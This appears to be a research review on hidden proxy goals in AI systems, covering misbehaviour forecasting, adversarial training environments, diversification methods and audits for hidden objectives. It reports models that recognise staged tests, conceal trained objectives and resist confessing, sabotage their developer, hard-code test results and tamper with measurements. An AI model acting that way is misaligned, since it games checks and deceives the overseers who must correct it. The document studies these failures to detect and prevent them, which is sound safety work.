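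OpenAI tested its forecasts of model misbehaviour against real use. Williams and colleagues took people's conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer, and had the new model write a replacement. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers and compared the rates with those observed after release. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

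The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was much further off. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute this error mainly to differences between the replay software and the live service. They estimate that without them, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5, so changes in what people asked between one model and the next seem to have mattered less.

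The forecasts were most useful when behaviour changed. In 8 of the 11 categories of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 with GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than assuming no change. Across all 20 categories, they were no more accurate on average than that assumption, because many rates hardly changed.

OpenAI also states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At ten million messages a day, a behaviour just below that rate could still occur about 50 times a day. Williams and colleagues add that their results shouldn't be taken as evidence that forecasts would hold up after a sudden jump in what models can do. Jones and colleagues assume that the prompts in testing and in use come from the same source. These methods can therefore forecast rare behaviour quite well in familiar kinds of use, but they largely can't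 forecast the effects of a proxy goal that appears only in a new kind of situation.

### How long real proxies waited

The known cases have very different timescales.

| Case | Preference or habit in place | Exposing change | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for sugar | Probably long before farming | Abundant sugar, nearly a fifth of English calories by 1900 | Loss of fitness measured in mice in 2013, unsettled in people |
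| Jewel beetles and bottles | Before bottles existed, date unknown | Twentieth-century beer bottles | 1981 |
| Mayflies on roads | Before paved roads, date unknown | Asphalt | Cause reported in 1998 |
| Small families | Unknown, since the underlying desire is in dispute | Births fell from the eighteenth century in France and from the late nineteenth in Britain | Effect on long-run fitness still in dispute |
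| CoinRun agents | Within 200 million training steps | Researchers moved the coin | Same experiment, published in 2022 |
| COVID-19 detectors | Training in 2020 | X-rays from other hospitals | 2020 |

Yong and colleagues date farming to about 12,000 years ago, industry to about 250 years ago and information technology to about 50. If the liking for sweetness is older than farming, it coincided with a need for energy for many thousands of years before refined sugar became cheap. The COVID-19 detectors' shortcuts were discovered within the year.

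That contrast doesn't show that proxies in machines are naturally short-lived. Researchers found the machine cases quickly because they went looking for them and made the exposing change themselves, whereas people laid asphalt for other reasons and exposed the mayflies' preference by accident. An animal and a program also get different amounts of experience in a year. A CoinRun agent can play far more levels in training than a person could in a lifetime.

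### Exposure and recognition

The last two columns of the table show when two separate periods end. The wait for exposure ends when the proxy first produces behaviour that differs from pursuit of the intended goal. The proxy is then no longer strictly hidden, but people may take a long time to notice it or understand what they are seeing.

A small extension of the earlier calculation shows how much this delay can matter. Suppose that a distinguishing situation arises with probability $p$ per use and that someone recognises the behaviour for what it is with probability $d$ each time. The average wait for exposure is $1/p$ uses, but the average wait for recognition is

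$$\frac{1}{p\,d}$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and $d$ is 1 in 1,000, the first case occurs after 10,000 uses on average, and someone first recognizes one after 10 million. By then, about 1,000 cases have occurred.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives dates for a mostly harmless example, in which the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The first clear measurement came in November 2025, after a safety researcher had noticed a few of the creatures and asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The increase did not seem especially alarming at the time.

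OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when the creatures became more common again. The "Nerdy" setting, which gave the model a playful personality, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. A reward meant to encourage this personality had tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI withdrew the setting in March 2026 and published its findings on 29 April.

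The reward itself partly caused the habit, so this isn't goal misgeneralization in the strict sense. But OpenAI had applied the reward only in the Nerdy setting, and the habit spread to answers outside it. OpenAI didn't find the cause until after GPT-5.5 had started training, so that model picked up the habit too, and the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress it.

An odd word is easy to count once someone thinks to do so, but other early signs can have an innocent explanation. For example, people had seen mayflies swarming over roads and supposed that the insects were using the roads as landmarks. Another trend can also hide the effect. Because more children survived, population kept growing long after birth rates began to fall.

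### Why there is no general figure

It is hard to calculate an average for how long proxy goals stay hidden. The start is often unknown, because fossils rarely show what animals preferred and developers seldom test a model for a proxy at every stage of training. The end depends on outside events as much as on the proxy. If brewers had chosen a different bottle, male jewel beetles' preference would have gone unnoticed for longer. The periods also lack a common unit, because animal generations can't be converted into training steps or uses of a chatbot.

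The known cases are also a biased sample, since a proxy is recorded only after something exposes it. Averaging how long these proxies stayed hidden would tend to give too short a time, because it leaves out proxies that are still hidden, some of which may never be exposed.

Even in an unchanging environment, there may be no finite average to report. Suppose a forecaster starts by treating every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely and then sees $N$ clean tests. The probability that the next $M$ uses are clean too is

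$$\frac{N+1}{N+M+1}$$

After 10,000 clean tests, the forecaster should put the chance of a first failure within the next 10,000 uses at about 50%. But the forecaster's average wait for that failure is infinite, because the tests can't rule out values of $p$ very close to zero, and the wait $1/p$ grows without limit as $p$ shrinks.

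## Can tests expose a proxy goal before the environment changes?

A tester can deliberately create a situation that reveals a proxy goal instead of waiting for one to occur. Biologists did this with plaster eggs, and Langosco and colleagues did it by moving the coin in CoinRun. Both groups had a good idea of which cue to vary. Finding a revealing situation is harder when nobody knows what the proxy is. One approach is to have a program search for situations in which the system does much worse than it could.

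### Training against an adversary

Abdel Sadek and colleagues base this search on regret, which is how far a policy's return falls short of the best possible one. They set up a game in which a program called the *adversary* picks levels where the policy's regret is high. The policy trains on those levels until its regret falls, and the adversary then picks new ones.

Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner of the maze. When the cheese is in the corner, the mouse's regret (the reward it misses by not acting optimally) is zero, so the adversary gets no reward for picking those levels. When the cheese is elsewhere, regret is large, so the adversary keeps picking those levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese, even if nobody has identified the corner as the proxy goal.

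The aim of the game is *minimax regret*, the lowest worst-case regret that a policy can achieve:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Here $\Lambda$ can be any mix of the levels that the adversary is able to choose.

An adversary that selected mazes only for low scores would choose ones where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. The mouse can't learn anything there, because every policy scores zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents against adversaries of this kind, the agents didn't become competent in any levels. An adversary that selects for regret leaves out unsolvable mazes, because their regret is zero.

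### Why the guarantee holds

A proxy-seeking policy can pass ordinary training if levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal are rare enough. Theorem 2 of the same paper shows that minimax regret doesn't have this weakness. If a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, then its average return in use is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, whatever the mix of levels.

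The proof has three steps:

$$G^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})\ \le\ \max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)\ \le\ \min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi';\Lambda)+\varepsilon\ =\ \varepsilon$$

The first step holds because the adversary could have chosen the mix of levels that occurs in use, so regret in use can't exceed worst-case regret. The second is the assumption that training came within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The third holds because a policy that can see which level it is in can do the best thing in each, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero.

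This argument doesn't depend on $\alpha$, the share of distinguishing levels in training. The proxy-seeking policy in the earlier example passed ordinary training with a tolerance of 0.01, but it fails the minimax test at the same tolerance because its regret in a distinguishing level is more than 0.8. Any policy that passes the minimax test loses at most 0.01 in use.

If the adversary is imperfect but always picks levels whose regret is within $\eta$ of the highest possible, the guarantee weakens by only $\eta$, so the loss in use is at most $\varepsilon+\eta$.

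The third step can fail if the policy can't see everything that matters. Suppose some levels contain two closed doors with cheese behind one of them, and the mouse may open only one. It has to guess, so its worst-case regret can't fall below 0.5. A mouse that runs to the corner in other levels then does no worse by the minimax standard, as long as its regret there is at most 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a refined version of the rule could remove it.

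### Results in three grid worlds

No program can check every level, so the researchers tested two approximate adversaries in Cheese in the Corner, Cheese on a Dish, and Keys and Chests. Each adversary stores 4,096 levels with high estimated regret.

The first, *robust prioritized level replay* (PLR), draws new levels from the ordinary training mix, keeps those with the highest regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. It can only reuse levels it has already drawn at random. The second, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many similar levels from a rare distinguishing level that had already been found.

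Both adversaries need a value for the best possible return in each level, and the researchers supplied it in two ways. One method uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. The other solves the level with an algorithm to find the true maximum. The second method simulates a better estimator than developers usually have, since few real tasks can be solved exactly.

When 1% of the training levels in Cheese in the Corner were distinguishing, ordinary training produced misgeneralization, but all four combinations of adversary and estimator prevented it. ACCEL with exact regret prevented it in all three environments at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000. In most cases, the adversaries made distinguishing levels a much larger share of the agents' training, as the theory predicts.

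The extra search roughly doubled the training time in the two cheese mazes, from about 40 minutes to 80. When the researchers tested 122 cheese positions in one maze, some of the mice trained against an adversary still failed at certain ones.

Neither adversary could find a distinguishing level if the training mix contained none. The researchers then let ACCEL's edits move the cheese anywhere in the maze, and ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even at $\alpha=0$. This is encouraging, but the researchers had to make the cheese's position editable.

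### Why the search failed in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's past returns. Levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one have few chests, so an agent that keeps collecting unnecessary keys seldom gets a high return there by luck. Its best past return is therefore a poor estimate of the best possible one.

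The following numbers are invented to show how this misleads the adversary.

| | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Agent's best return so far | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Agent's current average | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| True regret | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Estimated regret | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The adversary would keep the ordinary level and discard the one that exposes the proxy. In the extreme case, an agent that always does equally badly has an estimated regret of zero. ACCEL can also edit levels, which apparently made this problem worse by filling the store with copies of levels that don't expose the proxy.

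*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because calculating it requires the optimal policy. A popular alternative is to choose levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. This could miss proxy goals, since an agent that always ignores the cheese never solves the level that would expose its proxy goal.

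Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also found that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels. They propose a new estimate that identifies them better and improves training, especially in larger environments. They aim to improve generalisation overall, so it is still unclear how much the new estimate helps with proxy goals.

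Another option, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest, is to train a second agent to estimate the best return. This would work only if the second agent pursued the intended goal where the first doesn't. If both learned to hoard keys, they would get similar returns and the estimated regret would again be close to zero.

### Adversarial environments for language models

Developers of language models have begun to use related methods. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) includes adversarial environment design among the ways to create training environments for models that reason at length. These methods are meant to give models useful experience without relying on people to write every task.

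In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a language model helped redesign its own training environment, a game in which several agents must find paths across a grid. After each stage of training, the model received a summary of its behaviour and failures, then proposed settings for the next stage. Successful redesigns targeted specific kinds of failure rather than simply making the game harder.

This method starts from failures that have already occurred. A hidden proxy goal produces no failures until a test separates it from the intended goal, so the model would have none to report. An adversary that searches for regret can try new levels before anyone has seen a failure. But it needs a measure of the best possible result, which is much harder to define for a conversation or a week of programming than for a maze.

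### Training models that disagree

A developer can also look for ambiguity in the training data. If several rules fit the data equally well, the developer can train a model for each rule and find where the models' outputs differ.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced a method of this kind called DivDis. Its example is a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which could learn to recognise either the animal or the background. The two rules would give different labels to a photograph of a cow in the desert, so the correct label would show which rule to keep.

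DivDis trains one network with several outputs, or *heads*. Every head must label the training images correctly. The heads also receive unlabelled images from the new environment, and training pushes their answers there to be statistically independent of one another. Leaving out an optional term that keeps a head from giving every image the same label, the quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\ne j} I(f_i,f_j)$$

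where $L(f_i)$ is the error of head $i$ on the training images, $I(f_i,f_j)$ is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers on the unlabelled images, and $\lambda$ sets how much independence counts. Mutual information measures how much one answer reveals about another.

Suppose there are 100 unlabelled photographs, 25 for each combination of animal and background. A head that classifies by animal labels 50 of them "cow", and so does a head that classifies by background. They agree on "cow" for 25 photographs, the number expected if their labels were independent ($0.5\times0.5\times100$), so their mutual information is zero. A head that always gave the opposite label to the first would disagree with it more often, but its labels would be completely predictable from the first head's. It would be using the same feature in reverse, which is why DivDis doesn't simply reward disagreement.

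The developer then labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues tested this on bird photographs, using a training set in which every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. DivDis was right 82.4% of the time on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. An ordinary pair of independently trained networks scored 34.8%, probably because both relied on the same easy feature. In further tests, DivDis with four labelled images from the new environment did better than two other methods with 128.

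DivDis also did well on a more natural change, when it had to detect tumours in images from a hospital absent from the labelled data. It was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the next best method. But it needed unlabelled images from outside the hospitals in the labelled data.

### When disagreement helps

The accuracy of these methods depends heavily on the choice of unlabelled images. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, a similar method from *Agree to Disagree* that trains models to agree on the training data and disagree as much as possible elsewhere. D-BAT worked best when the shortcut gave the wrong answer on every unlabelled image, while DivDis worked best when the shortcut was right on half of them. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the images departed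 from a method's ideal mix.

In the cow example, suppose 90 of the 100 unlabelled photographs follow the old pattern. The animal and background rules agree on those 90, so their answers are far from independent, and DivDis would push at least one head away from a rule that the developer wants it to find. If all 100 follow the old pattern, the photographs can't separate the rules, and both methods do no better than chance.

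Benoit and colleagues also found that switching from the best network design or earlier training to the second-best could lower performance by up to 20 points. Training more than two models brought no meaningful improvement. So these methods find only a few of the rules that fit the data, and the intended rule may not be among them.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method, ACE, which tries to avoid unnecessary disagreement by training the models to disagree only on the unlabelled examples where they already disagree most. The developer must set a minimum for how often the rules give different answers. With the minimum at 10%, ACE did better than the other methods when the true rate was 10%, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With the minimum at 50%, it did best at rates of 50% or more and poorly below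 that.

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to a language model on a benchmark for detecting *measurement tampering*, in which a system makes measurements look good without achieving the result they are meant to measure. ACE was competitive with other methods even though it didn't use the measurements that might have been tampered with. The researchers call this an early application.

Later evidence from language models is less encouraging. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to get true answers from a model on tasks that people can't reliably judge. Some of these methods search the model's internal activity for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels. They may instead find a different pattern that stands out more.

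For example, the researchers gave a model pairs of solutions to math problems, one right and one wrong. In one version, a character in the prompt agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. In others, one solution had extra punctuation or a different tense. Performance fell most with the most noticeable features. Given a set of political statements, most methods sorted them by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

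Canavan and colleagues trained several predictors, hoping that at least one would track the truth. Combining predictors sometimes helped, but not reliably. Adding labelled examples from easier tasks didn't reliably help either. Benoit and colleagues found the same difficulty with images, but in Canavan and colleagues' setting, people can't easily supply the few correct labels needed to choose among the predictors.

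Even when these methods work, they show only which rules fit the data. They don't show which of those rules an existing model has learned, though a developer could test the model on examples where the rules disagree. Most of the evidence concerns classifiers, and it is unclear how well the approach would work for agents, whose candidate goals may lead to different actions only after many steps.

### Asking for help

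An agent might also notice that something has changed and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on the usual levels and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins and could let the expert choose its next move.

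In the first set of experiments, the agent asked for help when it was uncertain which action to take. The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty, and all improved its results. But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of the level. A coin in an odd place doesn't make a policy that runs to the right uncertain about its next action.

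The researchers then used a program that detects unusual observations. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the screen than on the raw image, in which the coin takes up very few pixels. Neither version did clearly better than asking for help at random moments, which did significantly better than asking when the agent was uncertain. Random asking probably did well because the requests came early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the coin.

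To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs directly on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. Developers normally can't do this because they don't have access to the new environment. Both programs did far better than asking at random. The program that received the screen image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that received only the agent's internal representation called the expert less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to ask for help near ledges, where coins were often found.

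Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state seems not to represent the coin, which the agent had never needed to notice. If so, neither the agent nor any method that relies on this state alone can recognise that the coin has moved.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, with more than 2,600 trained policies for deciding who should act. No method was consistently best, and the policies found were still substantially worse than the best possible ones. The tests covered unfamiliar tasks in general, so they show how hard it is to time requests for help but are weaker evidence about proxy goals in particular.

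Danesh and colleagues simulated the change so that they could choose among policies without access to the new environment. They trained a deliberately weak agent to stand in for the one that needs help, and used the original agent as the expert on its familiar levels. This worked well, but they had to know roughly how badly the original agent would do in the new environment, which is usually what a developer is trying to find out when there is a hidden proxy goal.

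### Limits of staged tests

All of these methods depend on which situations the tester can produce. Theorem 2 covers any mix of levels, but only levels that the adversary can choose. If the adversary can move the walls but not the cheese, no amount of searching would expose a mouse that runs to the corner. A tester could have safely simulated the open network and blocked task of the July 2026 incident, but only after realizing that both conditions might vary.

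An agent's training history may help testers decide what to vary. Brown and Young used it to predict what their maze agents would prefer in unfamiliar mazes, and their method also worked for kinds of training sequence they hadn't used to develop it. However, their objects differed only in colour and shape, so they had only a few features to consider, far fewer than a language model's training involves.

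The reward must also be right in the situations that the search finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but they note that rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases. Suppose the reward is wrong in 1 level out of 10,000. In ordinary training, a policy that pursues the intended goal loses at most 0.0001 of its average return by ignoring the mistake. But an adversary would measure high regret in that level and make the policy train on it repeatedly. The policy would then learn to follow the mistake. The code-checking model described earlier could fail in this way, because the engineer mislabels exactly the cases that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one.

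Finally, a model may recognise a staged situation and behave differently in it. A mouse in a grid world can't do this, but GPT-5.2 identified nearly all records of conventional tests as tests. In the terms of Theorem 2, a staged situation and its real counterpart are different levels if the model can tell them apart. A policy could have no regret in the staged level and high regret in the real one. If the adversary can produce only the staged level, the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the real one.

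Training on staged situations may teach a model the intended goal, or it may teach the model to pursue that goal only where there are signs of a test. Both policies do equally well in every situation the tester can generate, so more training of the same kind can't separate them. Using records of real conversations makes tests harder to recognise, but these records contain only situations that have already occurred. Testers have to invent any others, which makes those situations more likely to look like tests.

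## Can a proxy goal be found by looking inside the system?

Staged tests can miss a proxy goal because nobody thinks of the right situation or because the model recognises the test. Looking inside the system might avoid both problems, since two systems that act alike can compute their actions differently. Suppose two networks each steer a mouse through a maze where the cheese is always near the top right corner. One network locates the cheese and plans a route to it, while the other heads for the corner and finds the cheese there. The mice may take nearly the same path, but only the first network needs to keep track of the cheese. That difference might be visible in the networks' *activations*, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output.

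Researchers call methods that use a model's internals *white-box*, and methods that use only its inputs and outputs *black-box*.

### Tracking the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese always lay in a 5-by-5 region in the top right corner. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the corner, and occasionally ends up at neither.

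Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues' post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023) describes running the network on the same maze with and without cheese and comparing the activations at a layer about halfway through. That layer has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly follows the layout of the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. Peli Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese affected and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. The team inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that followed the cheese.

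A channel could track the cheese's position without influencing the mouse. To check, the researchers replaced the activations of all 11 channels with those from another maze and looked at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The mouse's most likely move there changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry some other information that affects its move.

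The researchers then set a single activation in channel 55 to a high value. The mouse often went to the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well the further the spot was from the mouse's usual route to the top right corner.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability per step that the mouse would take the direct path to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, it was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.695 per step, the mouse has only about a 3% chance of following a ten-step path without a detour. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than any edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the team didn't find.

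Some edits worked in only one direction. Subtracting the difference between the activations with and without cheese made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the corner made the mouse more attracted to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less attracted. The team wrote in their post that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses the channels.

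### Would this have predicted the mouse's choices?

The team made its best predictions from the mouse's behaviour rather than its activations. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A formula was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese.

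The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is a surprising factor, because only the number of steps would matter if the mouse were just trying to reach the cheese quickly. The mouse seems to be drawn to nearby cheese, even when walls make the route long.

The researchers fitted the formula to choices the mouse had already made in new mazes, and a developer wouldn't have those choices before the environment changed. The 11 channels show that the network tracks the cheese and uses its position, but not how far from the corner the cheese must be before the mouse passes it by.

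An internal signal can also change its meaning in a new setting. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) examines a later layer of the same network. It compares two mazes that differ by one wall, so that the route to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 was highly active when the route led up, and channel 73 was highly active when it led right.

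The author then selected mazes in which the mouse was at the fork and channel 73 was highly active.

| | Mazes like those in training | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse goes right | 98% | 98% |
| Route to the cheese leads right | 98% | 33% |

Someone who studied only the training mazes could reasonably have labelled this channel "the cheese is to the right". In most of the new mazes, the route to the corner led right and the route to the cheese did not. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the fork was on average closer to the cheese in the training-like mazes and the author didn't correct for this.

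Switching off channel 121 confirmed that such channels affect the mouse. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where the mouse seldom needs to go up, it found the cheese 52% of the time with the channel off and 40% with it on.

A proxy can stay hidden in the activations for the same reason it stays hidden in behaviour. If the cheese and the corner always lie in the same direction, a channel that tracks the direction of one also tracks the direction of the other. Researchers can edit a channel to see how it affects the mouse, but to learn what the channel responds to, they need mazes where the cheese and the corner lie in different directions.

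### One goal or many habits?

The network may have no single goal to find. Mini and colleagues conclude that it pursues several goals depending on the context, and that it represents them redundantly and in many places. An auditor who found one cheese-tracking channel and switched it off would leave the others working. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports a test in one maze that switched off 16 channels that seemed especially important. The mouse's behaviour changed a lot, but it would still have gone to the cheese.

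One reader of the team's post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation, since it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Editing it would then be like moving a mark on someone's map, which changes where they go but not what they want. Someone replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever in the network attracts the mouse to a target that follows the cheese. On this view, the channel is one part of the motivation, and any motivation must eventually break down into steps that don't look like motivations.

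The reply gives a sensible account of what the word could mean in a network and explains how a goal could exist without being stored in one place. But an auditor still needs to know which targets the system pursues and when. A mouse that wanted only to reach the corner might also track the cheese, for instance as a landmark, so finding a representation of the cheese isn't enough to show that the mouse wants it. Value estimates can also mislead, since the CoinRun agent's estimates favoured a wall that it ran straight past.

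### Teams searching for a hidden objective

The maze researchers already knew about the mouse's attraction to the corner. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could find an objective they didn't know about. One group trained a language model to have an objective and conceal it, and separate teams then tried to discover it. The objective was to give answers that the *reward model*, the program that scores a model's answers during training, would score highly. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

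Four teams are too few to compare tools reliably, and people can't play again once they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic therefore had AI agents repeat the game. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, partly because agents tended to fixate on early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

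White-box tools and a search of the training data were key to winning the game. In one run, a white-box tool led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the model. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they may succeed less often at finding other hidden objectives.

Finding a model that doesn't hide its aims is easier. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's usual audit on five models. Three had been trained to sabotage the company, but not to conceal what they were doing, and two were harmless. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models.

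### Which tools helped?

AuditBench allows a broader comparison, across 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each version to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

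An AI investigator could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. It made up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success across all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
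| Prefilling, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own answer. In prefilling, the investigator writes the start of the model's answer. All three did better than chat alone only when a helper model supplied many varied prompts, not when the investigator had to write them.

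Honesty steering shifts a model's activations in a direction meant to make it more honest. It hindered the investigation because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then followed false leads.

White-box tools helped most with models that had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. In the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points.

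Some gains were much larger than the averages suggest. On one of the models that showed scepticism about regulating AI, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a *sparse autoencoder*, which separates activations into features that people can label. It succeeded in 14 with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But it succeeded in 15 with black-box prefilling and a helper model.

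Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped to find it, but user sampling with a helper model led to its discovery in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. When asked to write a user's message, the models wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, which exposed the behaviour. This method is attractive because testers don't have to guess which situation to test, but it probably depends on the training data containing such users. If a proxy goal survived because the revealing situation never came up in training, the model would have no such examples to reproduce.

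Good evidence didn't always lead to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Two commenters on the *AuditBench* announcement thought these results count against white-box auditing. One considered them a serious setback because the researchers had trained the models to resist questioning but not internal inspection, so white-box tools should have had an advantage, and they mostly didn't. The other strongly agreed, but added that the results mainly show the weakness of current methods and are less informative about methods nobody has tried. That caveat is fair, but auditors can't yet rely on untried methods.

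### Information a model has and information it uses

White-box tools disappoint partly because a model's activations contain a lot of information that has little to do with its decision. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied this with 720 small language models, each trained to answer yes or no according to a secret rule. For example, a model might see ten facts about a car and use only two of them to decide whether to buy it. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation, and some had no training in explaining themselves.

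An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can help. Let $A_{\text{ask}}$ be the best accuracy that anyone could achieve from those ten decisions and the model's own explanation, and $A_{\text{tool}}$ the best accuracy with the tool's output as well. Then

$$A_{\text{tool}}-A_{\text{ask}}\le\sqrt{I/2}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the tool's output and the model's decision on a new input, given everything else the auditor knows. If $I$ is 0.005 nats, the tool can improve accuracy by at most $\sqrt{0.0025}=0.05$, or five percentage points. If the tool only repeats what the auditor could learn by asking, it can't improve accuracy.

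When models were truthful, asking them for an explanation worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When explanations were missing or false, the best tools were *gradient-based* methods, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the answer. They improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders and two other kinds of tool gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the output of such tools mostly reflected which facts were in the input and their values, whether or not the rule used them.

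The auditors here had to predict decisions on more inputs of the same kind. Looking inside the system could in principle help more with a hidden proxy goal, because past behaviour reveals almost nothing about what the system will do in a distinguishing situation. But a gradient computed on a familiar input measures influence on the system's behaviour for that input. Channel 73's strong influence on the mouse in the training mazes wouldn't alone have revealed that the channel would later point to the corner.

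### Are planted goals easier to find?

In all these audits, researchers had deliberately put the behaviour into the model, usually by fine-tuning it on a narrow set of examples. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites work by Julian Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning leaves differences in the model's activations that help an auditor work out what the training was for. If goals that arise in ordinary training leave fainter traces, the audits' success rates overstate how often auditors would find those goals.

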